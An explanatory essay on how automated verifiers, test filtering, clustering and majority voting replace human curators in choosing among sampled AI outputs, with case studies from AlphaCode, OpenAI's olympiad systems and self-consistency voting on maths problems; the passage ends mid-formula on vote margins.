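# Automated verifiers and sample filtering as replacements for human selection of AI outputs

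## What work does a person do by picking the best of several AI outputs?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a different answer each time it receives the same request. Some answers are better than others, so in the early years of these models a person usually read several and kept the one they liked. Computer programs now do much of this choosing. Some run tests on code that a model has written, some count how many answers agree, and some use a second model to score each answer. Whether these programs can replace the person depends on what the person contributed.

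The answers differ because they are generated partly at random. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The program that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One different word in the first sentence can therefore lead to a different essay. Users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature. At the lowest temperature, the program always takes the most likely token, which leaves almost nothing to choose from.

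A *sample* is one output from a model for a given task. In *curation*, a person chooses, retries or discards samples before anyone else sees them, which can distort the audience's view of the model in several ways. Someone who reruns a prompt until a decent answer appears shows the success and hides the earlier failures. Picking the best sample from a batch makes it look typical. Editing and splicing samples creates a text that the model never produced as a whole. A person who chooses among fresh continuations at every paragraph can even hide a model's tendency to become incoherent, because the person's choices keep the story coherent.

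### Two early cases

OpenAI was fairly open about its retries when it announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that a good sample took "a few tries". It said that about 50% of samples were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and warned of poor results on technical or esoteric material. It also printed the number of tries beside samples. In an archived copy of the announcement, the label on a story about unicorns gives the number as ten.

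That label is ambiguous. If someone reran the prompt until an acceptable story came out, ten tries suggest that roughly one sample in ten was acceptable. If someone generated ten stories and picked the best, several of the other nine may have been nearly as good. The number also doesn't account for the choice of which stories to show. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had hand-picked the published samples. It called this "some meta-cherry-picking" but believed the samples were "not too unrepresentative" of the model's output.

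The second case involved much heavier intervention. On 8 September 2020 the Guardian ran an opinion piece by GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, described how the Guardian produced it with Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley. The prompt asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI and included a ready-made introduction. Porr generated eight articles because the quality of GPT-3's writing varied, and Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. Veena S (2020), in a fact-check of the article, noted that the editors had also cut lines and paragraphs and changed the order in places.

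Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that the eight drafts differed in tone, some cheeky and some earnest, and that she wanted readers to see that range. Running one draft would have lost it, and running all eight seemed too much. The desk also pulls out the best arguments when it works with human writers, she said. She considered the result representative of "what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be".

The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) complained that the Guardian had published neither the raw drafts nor a record of its edits, so readers could not tell whether GPT-3 or the editors had done more of the work. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, said it would have been interesting to see the eight essays themselves. Martin Robbins, a science writer, compared the exercise to pasting together lines from spam e-mails and crediting the spammers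 with *Hamlet*.

Both sides have a point, but about different things. A compilation of the best passages is decent evidence of how good GPT-3's passages could get, but very weak evidence of what a reader would have got from a single run, which is what the headline led people to imagine. The analogy with ordinary editing also fails at one step, because a human columnist has usually thrown out the bad attempts before the editor sees anything, whereas Porr and Fontanella-Khan had to do that for GPT-3.

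### Counting the choice in bits

One crude way to measure the picker's contribution is to count the alternatives. Picking one output from N takes log2(N) *bits of selection*, where one bit is a choice between two equal options. Picking one from eight takes 3 bits, because halving eight three times leaves one. If OpenAI picked its unicorn story from ten, the choice took about 3.3 bits.

Bits add up quickly over a series of choices. Someone who writes a story with a model, and picks one of four continuations at each of ten paragraphs, makes ten choices of 2 bits each. The total of 20 bits is equivalent to choosing one story from about a million, although the model had to write only forty paragraphs. Splicing drafts together adds bits in the same way. If the Guardian's editors had run one of eight drafts whole, their choice would have come to 3 bits. Choosing ten passages, each from any of the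 eight drafts, would come to 30 bits, and ordering them could add as many as 22 more. These numbers are invented, since the Guardian never released the material needed to calculate the real total.

A count of the selection a person does must include searches that found nothing better. Suppose a person picks one of four drafts, reads two hundred more in the hope of something better, and then goes back to the first choice. They have chosen one draft from 204, which is about 7.7 bits of selection, rather than the 2 bits from choosing among the first four.

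In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed the general measure behind such counts, which applies to any process that steers towards some outcomes over others. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference and a way to measure the size of each part of the outcome space. To score the outcome that the process reached, one finds the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high, then takes the base-2 logarithm of that share's reciprocal to get a number of bits. If that share is one in a million, the score is about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, adds a default distribution as a baseline, describing what one would expect if nobody acted. For a language model, the natural default is its unfiltered output for the same prompt. On that baseline the prompt itself adds no bits, so the introduction that the Guardian supplied would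 not count, however much it improved all eight drafts.

One reader objected beneath the 2008 post that Yudkowsky's measure ignores the number of trials. The simple count of alternatives, log2(N), has the opposite fault of ignoring how good the result is. The two roughly agree when the picker ranks the samples correctly, because the best of eight then lands, on average, in the top ninth of everything the model would produce. Narrowing a pool improves it only as far as the picker can tell good from bad. A person who picks one of eight blindfolded makes 3 bits of selection by the simple count, but the result is on average no better than a single draw. An editor who always takes the longest of eight drafts also makes 3 bits of selection, all of it for length.

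Even for a careful picker, the bits go to very different uses. Gwern, in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, itemised the human contribution to one illustration made with the image generator Midjourney:

| Contribution | Upper bound, in bits |
|---|---|
| Over 9,000 earlier ratings that tuned the generator to Gwern's taste | 13 |
| A reference image for the style | 9 |
| The text prompt, about eight words | 20 |
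| 5 to 10 rounds of picking one image of four | 20 |
| Redrawing part of the image | 2.1 |
| Choice between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |

The total comes to about 65 bits, against fewer than 10 for a blogger who types a few words and takes the first image. All these figures are on the high side, because many of the choices were predictable and so carried less information. Picking contributed no more than writing the prompt did. Gwern also reckoned that about 25 bits, spread over the picking, redrawing and enlarging, were largely wasted, since many of the rejected images were malformed or missed the point. A better generator would remove much of that work, but the writer would still need to choose an image for a particular article, because the generator has no access to what the writer has in mind.

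### What a perfect picker could achieve

The value of choosing is easier to state for tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong. Four terms help describe the programs that took over from human curators. A *scaffold* is the ordinary program around a model that sends the prompts, runs the outputs, keeps or rejects them and stops the process. A *verifier* is an automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate output, such as a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, or another model acting as judge. A *selector* is the rule that picks the one or few candidates the scaffold submits, using a verifier, a vote or a score. The *criterion* is the standard for judging candidates, as distinct from the procedure that applies it. For example, if the criterion is that a program sorts every list correctly, the procedure might be to run it on twenty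 lists, which a bad program could pass.

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Researchers also write it pass@k. If each sample has probability p of being correct, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage is what remains:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) plots the curve using p = 0.04, meaning that one sample is right 4% of the time. The chance that at least one of fifty samples is right is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. A selector that always recognises a right answer would therefore succeed 87% of the time, compared with 4% for one that picks at random. Good selection, whether human or automatic, can add at most about 83 percentage points to the success rate.

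The formula holds only for independent draws from the same distribution, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. It fails once a person rewrites the prompt after reading the first answer, or once a model revises its own failed attempt. It also applies to one problem at a time. With fifty samples, a model that has a 4% chance on every problem in a set reaches 87% coverage, while a model that always solves 4% of the problems and never solves the others stays at 4%, even though both have the same average on single tries.

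In practice, p is unknown and has to be estimated from samples. Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting the observed success rate into the formula underestimates coverage on average. Suppose a model writes 20 programs and one works. The observed rate is 5%, so the formula gives a coverage of 40% for ten samples. But exactly half of the possible sets of ten programs include the one that works, so the better estimate is 50%. In general, if c of n samples are correct, their estimate of coverage for k samples is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This estimate needs at least k samples, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate can use fewer.

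Having a correct answer among many samples is of little use without some way to find it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that drawing more samples helps directly when a program can verify the results, but otherwise must be paired with a method of combining answers, such as a majority vote.

### Three jobs in one person

A human curator sets a criterion, applies it to each sample and decides when to stop. These tasks overlap when one person does them all, and people often discover what they want only while reading the drafts. The tasks become separate steps once a program takes over part of the work.

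The result depends as much on the selection criterion as on the samples. Fontanella-Khan wanted variety of tone, but an editor who wanted the most consistent argument could have made quite a different article from the same eight drafts, using the same number of bits of selection. We can't tell from the model or the number of alternatives which of them would have chosen better.

Applying the criterion is the repetitive part, so it is the most tempting to automate. Yudkowsky drew a comparison with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers did their optimisation once, while the program had to search for good moves in every game. Similarly, someone who writes a verifier puts a judgement into a procedure once, and the procedure can then run on any number of samples. This works well if the procedure captures the criterion accurately. A test suite can check that a program returns the right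 numbers, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether an output is thought-provoking.

The person also decides when to stop. Each further bit of selection requires doubling the pool of samples, and people tend to stop when they are satisfied or tired. Gwern, trying to illustrate a vampire reading of a short story by Gene Wolfe, wanted children skating near a New England church at sunset, and gave up with an image that still didn't clearly show the children skating. A software scaffold doesn't stop for these reasons, so someone has to give it a budget or a threshold in advance. The budget can be far larger than the number of samples any person would read. AlphaCode, a program-writing system that DeepMind presented in 2022, drew up to a million candidate programs for a single problem. At one program a minute, a person would need almost two years without sleep to look at them all.

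## How did AlphaCode choose ten programs out of a million?

Programming contests suit automatic selection because a program either solves the problem or doesn't, and each problem comes with a small test that anyone can run. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) explains how AlphaCode worked. DeepMind built it for contests on Codeforces, a website where tens of thousands of people compete every week. A contestant reads a problem, writes a program and submits it to a server, which runs it on a set of hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all. Each wrong submission carries a penalty.

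In one such problem, called Backspace, a program must decide whether someone typing one string of letters could end up with a second string by pressing backspace in place of some of the letters. The problem statement includes an example with four pairs of strings and the correct answers, which are yes, no, no and yes. A program that answered at random would get all four right one time in sixteen, so passing the example is only weak evidence that a program works. A hidden test can contain up to 100,000 pairs.

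To imitate the contest penalty for wrong submissions, Li and colleagues allowed AlphaCode ten submissions per problem, however many programs it generated. The selector could use the problem statement and its examples, as a human contestant can, but not the hidden tests. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten submissions passed.

### From a million samples to ten

A million samples are of little use if most of them repeat the same idea, so the team varied the prompt. The model wrote half of its programs in Python and half in C++. Each problem in its training data was labelled with a difficulty rating and with tags for the kind of method it needed, such as "brute force" or "number theory". Contestants don't see these labels on a new problem, so the scaffold drew tags and a rating at random for each sample. On one problem about prime numbers, the tag "number theory" led to 29 correct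 programs in about 2,000 samples, while "brute force" led to 9. Changing the tags from sample to sample worked better than giving the model the problem's true tags.

The scaffold then ran every program on the example tests and threw out those that failed, which removed about 99% of them. For the largest model, with 41 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 0.73% of programs passed on average. The filter lets through many incorrect programs but rejects few correct ones, because a program that fails an example test is almost always wrong. It can reject a correct program when a problem has several acceptable answers and the program prints a different one from the example. In the contest trials, the team rewrote the example answers to such problems in their most common form, and conceded that this gave AlphaCode a slight advantage.

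On roughly 10% of problems, no sample passed the examples. On many others, thousands did, and picking ten of those at random would waste submissions on programs that look different but behave the same. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model to generate new test inputs from a problem description. It didn't supply the correct outputs, which nobody has during a contest. The scaffold ran the programs that had passed the examples on these new inputs and clustered those with identical outputs. Some of the inputs broke the problem's rules but could still help distinguish programs.

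Finally, the scaffold took one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, until it had ten. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it went through them again and took a second program from each.

Submitting programs from the largest clusters first worked better than any other order the team tried. Li and colleagues suggested that this was because programs can be wrong in many ways, whereas correct programs tend to behave alike. Suppose that 10,000 programs pass the examples and 500 of them are correct. Ten random picks would include a correct program about 40% of the time. But if the 500 correct programs all give the same outputs, they form one cluster, which misses the top ten only if ten different mistakes are each more common than the right answer. The method fails when many programs share the same few mistakes, and it's less reliable on problems with several acceptable answers,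 because correct programs can be in different clusters.

The filter keeps one program in a hundred, cutting a million to about ten thousand, which is 6.6 bits of selection. Clustering then cuts ten thousand to ten, which is another 10 bits. The server can add up to 3.3 more by testing the ten submissions in turn until one passes. Clustering therefore does more of the selection than the filter, but on weaker evidence, because it only compares programs with each other, while the filter compares a program's output with a known right answer.

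### What the selection was worth

Li and colleagues measured the results on 117 problems that had appeared after all the training data. The figures for the 41-billion-parameter model show the share of problems solved with ten submissions:

| Samples per problem | Bits to reach ten | Filter, then random picks | Filter, then clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
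| 100,000 | 13.3 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.6 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Increasing the number of samples roughly a thousandfold, or ten doublings, raised the solve rate with clustering from 21.0% to 34.2%, or from about 25 problems to 40. Each doubling added about 1.3 percentage points on average, so further gains soon require a lot of computation. On a second set of 165 newer problems, the same system solved 29.6% with 100,000 samples.

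The team also compared four ways of choosing the submissions: ten random samples, ten random samples from those that passed the examples, the full method with clusters, and a perfect selector. Random picking did no better with a larger pool. Even on the problems the largest model could solve, only about 1.5% of its samples passed the examples, so ten random picks would have included one that passed at most about 14% of the time. Filtering made the extra samples useful, and clustering added a smaller improvement.

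Clustering should matter more as the pool of samples grows. A filter that keeps 1% of 1,000 samples leaves about ten programs, so there is usually little left to choose. For AlphaCode's 1-billion-parameter model, clustering made no real difference with 1,000 samples but raised the solve rate from 24.2% to 28.4% with a million. The 41-billion-parameter model's gains were less regular, and its gain at a million samples was about three problems out of 117.

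The full method still fell far short of a perfect selector, and the filtering results suggest that choosing among the remaining programs was hard. With a million samples, the largest model produced at least one program that passed the examples on 92% of the problems, or about 108 of the 117, but the system solved only about 40. On the other 68 or so, either every program that passed was wrong or the selector missed a correct one.

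Some of these misses also showed up in the contest trials. Li and colleagues entered AlphaCode's programs in simulated versions of ten Codeforces contests held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. Its average rank was in the top 54.3%, close to the median competitor, and ranged from the top 20.9% in one contest to the top 73.9% in another. AlphaCode needed only 2.4 submissions on average for each problem it solved, so when a correct program was selected, it was usually among the first submitted. Later runs removed the limit of ten submissions per problem, and the average rank improved to the top 48.8% because AlphaCode could submit correct programs from far down the list, but it made 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved.

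AlphaCode automated testing and submitting but did no debugging, although DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) says the system "replaces competitors' trial-and-error process" of debugging, compiling, testing and submitting. When a program failed on the example, AlphaCode discarded it instead of finding and repairing the fault as a human contestant would, and did not use the failure to guide later attempts. It compensated by generating an enormous number of new programs. People still supplied the criterion, since the problem setters had written both the examples and the hidden tests.

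### When the hidden tests are too weak

All of these solve rates depend on tests, and tests can accept wrong programs, which are called *false positives*. To look for them in existing collections of problems, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. In APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, 60% of the accepted programs were wrong. In HumanEval, the Python exercises that Chen and colleagues had published with their estimate of coverage, the figure was 30%. With the raw tests that the AlphaCode team had gathered from Codeforces, it was 62%, partly because the website doesn't display its longer tests in full.

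The team then made more tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping two letters. They ran 30 programs already known to be correct on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The false-positive rate fell to 4%, or two programs out of 50.

The tests improved less at catching slow programs. Contest problems set a time limit, and a correct method can be too slow for large inputs. In the improved collection, 46% of the accepted programs that the team examined were either wrong or too slow. The solve rates above are therefore somewhat too high. So is the estimate for the perfect selector, because it counts a problem as solved if even one program in a million wrongly passes the tests. The contest ranks don't have this problem, because Codeforces ran the submitted programs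 on its own full tests.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) found a similar weakness in programs that DeepMind had published as examples of AlphaCode's work. They took 22 C++ programs that had solved their problems and ran them on inputs of the largest size each problem allowed. Eight exceeded a five-second limit, while the most similar human programs averaged less than 1.5 seconds on every problem. The researchers built these inputs themselves, so the official tests might not have caught all eight, but the result shows how a selector that checks only small examples can choose programs that work only on small inputs.

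### AlphaCode 2 adds a scorer

AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023, using versions of Gemini Pro, one of Google's general-purpose language models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes much the same steps. The system again drew up to a million samples per problem, this time only in C++ and from several differently trained models. The example tests removed about 95% of them, leaving an average of 50,000 programs. The scaffold sorted these into clusters and kept the ten largest.

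The new step was choosing a program within each cluster. AlphaCode had treated the members of a cluster as interchangeable, although programs that agree on the invented inputs can still differ on the hidden tests. DeepMind trained a second version of Gemini Pro to estimate the probability that a program was correct, and the scaffold submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster. This shifted the balance of the selection, with the example tests now accounting for 4.3 bits and the clusters and the scorer together for 12.3.

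DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from twelve contests. It solved 43% of them within ten submissions, against 25% for the original AlphaCode, and ranked above an estimated 85% of participants. The report doesn't separate the scorer's effect from that of the better models. The models clearly mattered a great deal, because AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match the original with a million. A filter that keeps 5% of 100 samples leaves only five to choose from.

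Competitive programmers doubted that the contests supported such a high rank. Some were division 2 rounds, which Codeforces intends for lower-rated competitors, and the rest were combined rounds for both divisions. None were division 1 rounds, which the strongest competitors enter. DeepMind had also used past contests, whose solutions were already online, although it could have entered live ones. A member of the team replied that they had gone to great lengths to keep the test problems out of the training data, and that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly all the problems it had trained on, a far higher share than in any test contest. That gap is good evidence against widespread leakage, although it can't rule out a few leaked problems. The reply doesn't answer the objection about divisions, so the 85% describes the system's rank in a somewhat easier field.

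Human programmers could still improve the selection by specifying extra properties that a correct program should have. When the scaffold also filtered by those properties, the estimated rank rose above the 90th percentile. The programmers helped set the criterion but didn't choose among the 50,000 programs. DeepMind gave no further details, such as how many programmers took part or how long they spent on each problem, so it's hard to compare the value of their help with the effort it took.

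### How contest systems have chosen since 2025

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the most detailed later test of this kind of pipeline. It describes o1-ioi, a system that competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. The system used a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Each olympiad problem has several subtasks that earn separate points, and contestants may make up to 50 submissions per problem.

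The scaffold drew 10,000 samples for each subtask. The model wrote programs to generate test inputs and others to check that those inputs were valid. The scaffold clustered the samples by their outputs and ranked them using a learned scorer, the public tests and the model's own tests. It started with the hardest subtasks. OpenAI had tuned the ranking weights by simulating submissions to past olympiads.

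This elaborate selector scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 random submissions. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score was 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The selector therefore recovered only about 28% of the difference between random picking and submitting everything. In simulated Codeforces contests, where OpenAI did use division 1 rounds, the same model had a rating of 1807 without any selection. The full method raised it to 2214, and about 70% of that gain came from the simplest step, rejecting programs that failed the public tests, which alone raised the rating to 2092.

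OpenAI then tried a newer reasoning model, o3, on the same olympiad problems with a much cruder selector. It drew 1,024 samples per problem, submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, and scored 395.64. The o3 model had often tested its own programs before giving an answer, sometimes by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing the outputs, so part of the selection had already happened within each sample. Because o3 was also a stronger model, the comparison doesn't show that the cruder selector worked better for it than clustering would have.

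At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit, "with no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", according to Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2025). The first submission was correct on eleven of the twelve problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions, for a total of 20. The best human team solved eleven problems. OpenAI also said, as quoted by VentureBeat, that the contest's judging system scored these submissions in the same way as the human teams' entries.

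The phrase about the harness probably means that nobody had written special rules for clustering and ranking, of the kind OpenAI's engineers had written a year earlier. An OpenAI researcher later confirmed that the models could run their code in an isolated environment without internet access. *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*, an eWeek article that draws on an interview with Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI, reports that both models made several attempts at a problem before the experimental model decided what to submit. Some ordinary program must have run those attempts and passed the candidates along. Because the model chose among several attempts, a correct first submission doesn't mean that the first sample was correct. OpenAI didn't say how many candidates the model chose from, so nobody outside the company can calculate the bits of selection.

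Google's entry at the same finals solved ten of the twelve problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, wrote that several copies of Gemini each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then revised their solutions based on all the attempts. AlphaCode's samples, by contrast, never influenced each other. Lin and Cheng didn't explain how Gemini's system chose a final program.

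Hand-built selectors are still in use. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) presents GenCluster, which is similar in design to AlphaCode. It generates thousands of programs per subtask, clusters them by behaviour, and ranks the clusters in a tournament where a language model compares programs in pairs. With it, models that anyone can download reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard for the first time. Its developers listed familiar weaknesses: the invented tests don't cover every behaviour, and the judging model sometimes ranks the wrong program higher.

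The strongest results of 2026 also involved some scaffolding. In July an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Japan, and finished well ahead of every human finalist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described it as a model with a small harness that let it use more computation. After two hours and multiple attempts, the system had not yet solved two of the problems.

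*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reported that a system built for the 2026 informatics olympiad scored 535.4 points out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human contestant. The paper also introduced GenCorrect, a procedure that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines a varied set of solutions. On the previous year's problems, GenCorrect raised a smaller model's score from 291 to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

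## Why can a majority vote find the right answer without a verifier?

A scaffold can run a programming contest's example test on every candidate. A maths word problem usually comes with no such test, and the person asking may not know the answer. The scaffold can still choose among samples by submitting the most common final answer. This is called *majority voting*, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, not more than half. AlphaCode's preference for large clusters of programs that behave alike was already a kind of vote.

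Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it *self-consistency*. Their prompt began with a few worked examples, which led the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The scaffold drew 40 samples for each question, with enough randomness to vary the reasoning. For arithmetic, a small program extracted only the first number after the words "The answer is" from each sample, and the scaffold submitted the most common one. The procedure doesn't check any answers or require training a second model.

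In one problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. At the lowest temperature, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. One subtracted both distances from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Like AlphaCode's clustering, majority voting relies on correct solutions agreeing with each other more often than wrong ones do.

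Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. These models are long out of date, but the experiments also showed that the gain came mainly from sampling different lines of reasoning. With another Google model, LaMDA-137B, voting across 40 random orderings of the prompt's worked examples, each run at the lowest temperature, raised GSM8K accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting across 40 lines of reasoning sampled from a single prompt raised it to 27.7%.

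### When 40% of the votes is enough

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers. In a vote of 40 samples, the right answer gets 16 votes on average and each wrong answer gets four. The right answer wins about 99% of the time, even though any single sample is more likely to be wrong than right.

Now suppose that 45% of the samples give the same wrong answer and the remaining 15% are scattered among other wrong answers. A single sample is still right 40% of the time, but a vote of 100 samples is right only about 29% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 about 4%. The right answer wins only if it happens to outnumber the most common wrong one, which becomes less likely as the number of samples grows.

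The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, in which each member is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the group's accuracy rises toward 100% as it grows. With p = 0.6, a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a group of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse. With p = 0.4, the group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

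Samples from one model meet some of these conditions better than human jurors do. Separate runs on the same question can't influence each other, and each has the same chance of being right. But that chance varies from question to question, and on some questions the most likely answer is wrong. Across a set of questions, the votes are correlated, because a wrong sample suggests that the question is hard and that the other samples are probably wrong too.

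*Odds Law* (2026) analyzes two-option votes in which the voters share a cause of error. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared cause has pushed each voter's accuracy below one half. The paper also calculates how many independent votes would give an equally steady vote share. If every pair of votes has a correlation of γ, n votes are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent votes, which never exceeds 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand votes are equivalent to slightly less than five independent ones.

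Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2019) that independence and competence conflict in human groups too. They reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because it rests on unjustified premises, but defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

### Asking several models

Polling different models does not ensure that their errors are independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not fully explain the majority's lower score, since an equal vote also lets weak models outvote strong ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting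 thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used votes from 28 language models on four tasks, also found that errors often fall on the same cases.

### What the vote converges on

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that as the number of samples from one model grows without limit, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most probable answer. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. Expected accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast, which is why most of the benefit usually comes early. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with five or ten samples.

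A majority vote can beat a single run at the lowest temperature because that run follows only one line of reasoning. Several other lines may each be less likely but lead to the same answer, and their combined probability can be higher. Voting can therefore find the answer the model is most likely to reach overall, even when a single run misses it.

A majority vote adds no criterion from outside the model. If most samples misread a question in the same way, the vote selects the answer based on that misreading. A sample with faulty reasoning also gets a full vote. For example, Wang and colleagues printed a sample that correctly denied that Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, but they acknowledged that the population figures in its reasoning were not exactly correct. A person reading the solutions could have noticed this, but the scaffold discards the reasoning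 before it counts the votes.

### The plateau on MATH

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how often a vote can miss a correct answer that is among the samples. They drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for each of 128 problems in MATH, a collection generally harder than GSM8K. The share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers also selected answers by a plain vote and by two methods that used a learned scorer. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy among the three was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

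In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the same samples and found that the plain vote stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. The right answer was the most common one on about 55 of the 128 problems but appeared at least once on 126. On about 71 problems, therefore, the scaffold had a correct answer among its samples but submitted a different one.

The vote was still useful, because a single sample was right only 27% of the time on average. But going from 100 samples to 10,000, which adds 6.6 bits of selection by the simple count of alternatives, barely improved the result. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems, so their correct answers appeared too rarely to win the vote. Brown and colleagues point out that finding a few more of these rare answers raises coverage without changing which answer is most common.

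Some of that coverage may be luck. A sample counts as correct if its final answer matches, so a model with 10,000 tries has many chances to guess it. Pythia-160M, a model about fifty times smaller, answered only 0.27% of MATH problems correctly with one try but reached 57% coverage with 10,000. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the Llama model's correct solutions and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but those solutions came from the easier GSM8K. A selector that required sound reasoning might therefore score somewhat below 98% on MATH, though probably still far above 43%.

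### When more votes lower accuracy

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that accuracy can eventually fall, not just level off, as a scaffold adds votes. They ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on several sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the model had to choose among four verdicts on the evidence for each of 500 factual claims. Its accuracy on that set first rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000.

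The cause was a mixture of easy and hard questions. On one easy claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so adding votes made the majority more likely to be right. On a hard one, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so adding votes made the majority more likely to be wrong. Overall accuracy rises with more votes only while accuracy on the easy questions improves faster than accuracy on the hard ones declines.

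The effect is easy to reproduce with two possible answers. In the table below, 60% of the questions are easy and the rest are hard. The model is right 85% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, two rates that Chen and colleagues used in their simulations.

| Votes | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
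| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 60.8% |

Five votes are the best choice here. By seven, accuracy on the easy questions has little room to improve, while accuracy on the hard ones is still falling. With 101 votes, the system does worse than with a single sample. Accuracy can also fall first and then rise. When Chen and colleagues set the rates at 65% and 10%, overall accuracy fell at first because accuracy on the hard questions quickly dropped to almost zero. It then recovered as accuracy on the easy ones slowly improved.

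Chen and colleagues could predict the best number of calls by fitting a curve to a small set of questions. Voting needs no verifier, but fitting the curve requires knowing the right answers to those questions, since the votes alone don't show which ones are hard.

### Using the margin

The size of the winning margin carries information that a bare result leaves out. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula for two options. If each vote is right with probability p, and the winner leads by d votes, the winner is correct with probability

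1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

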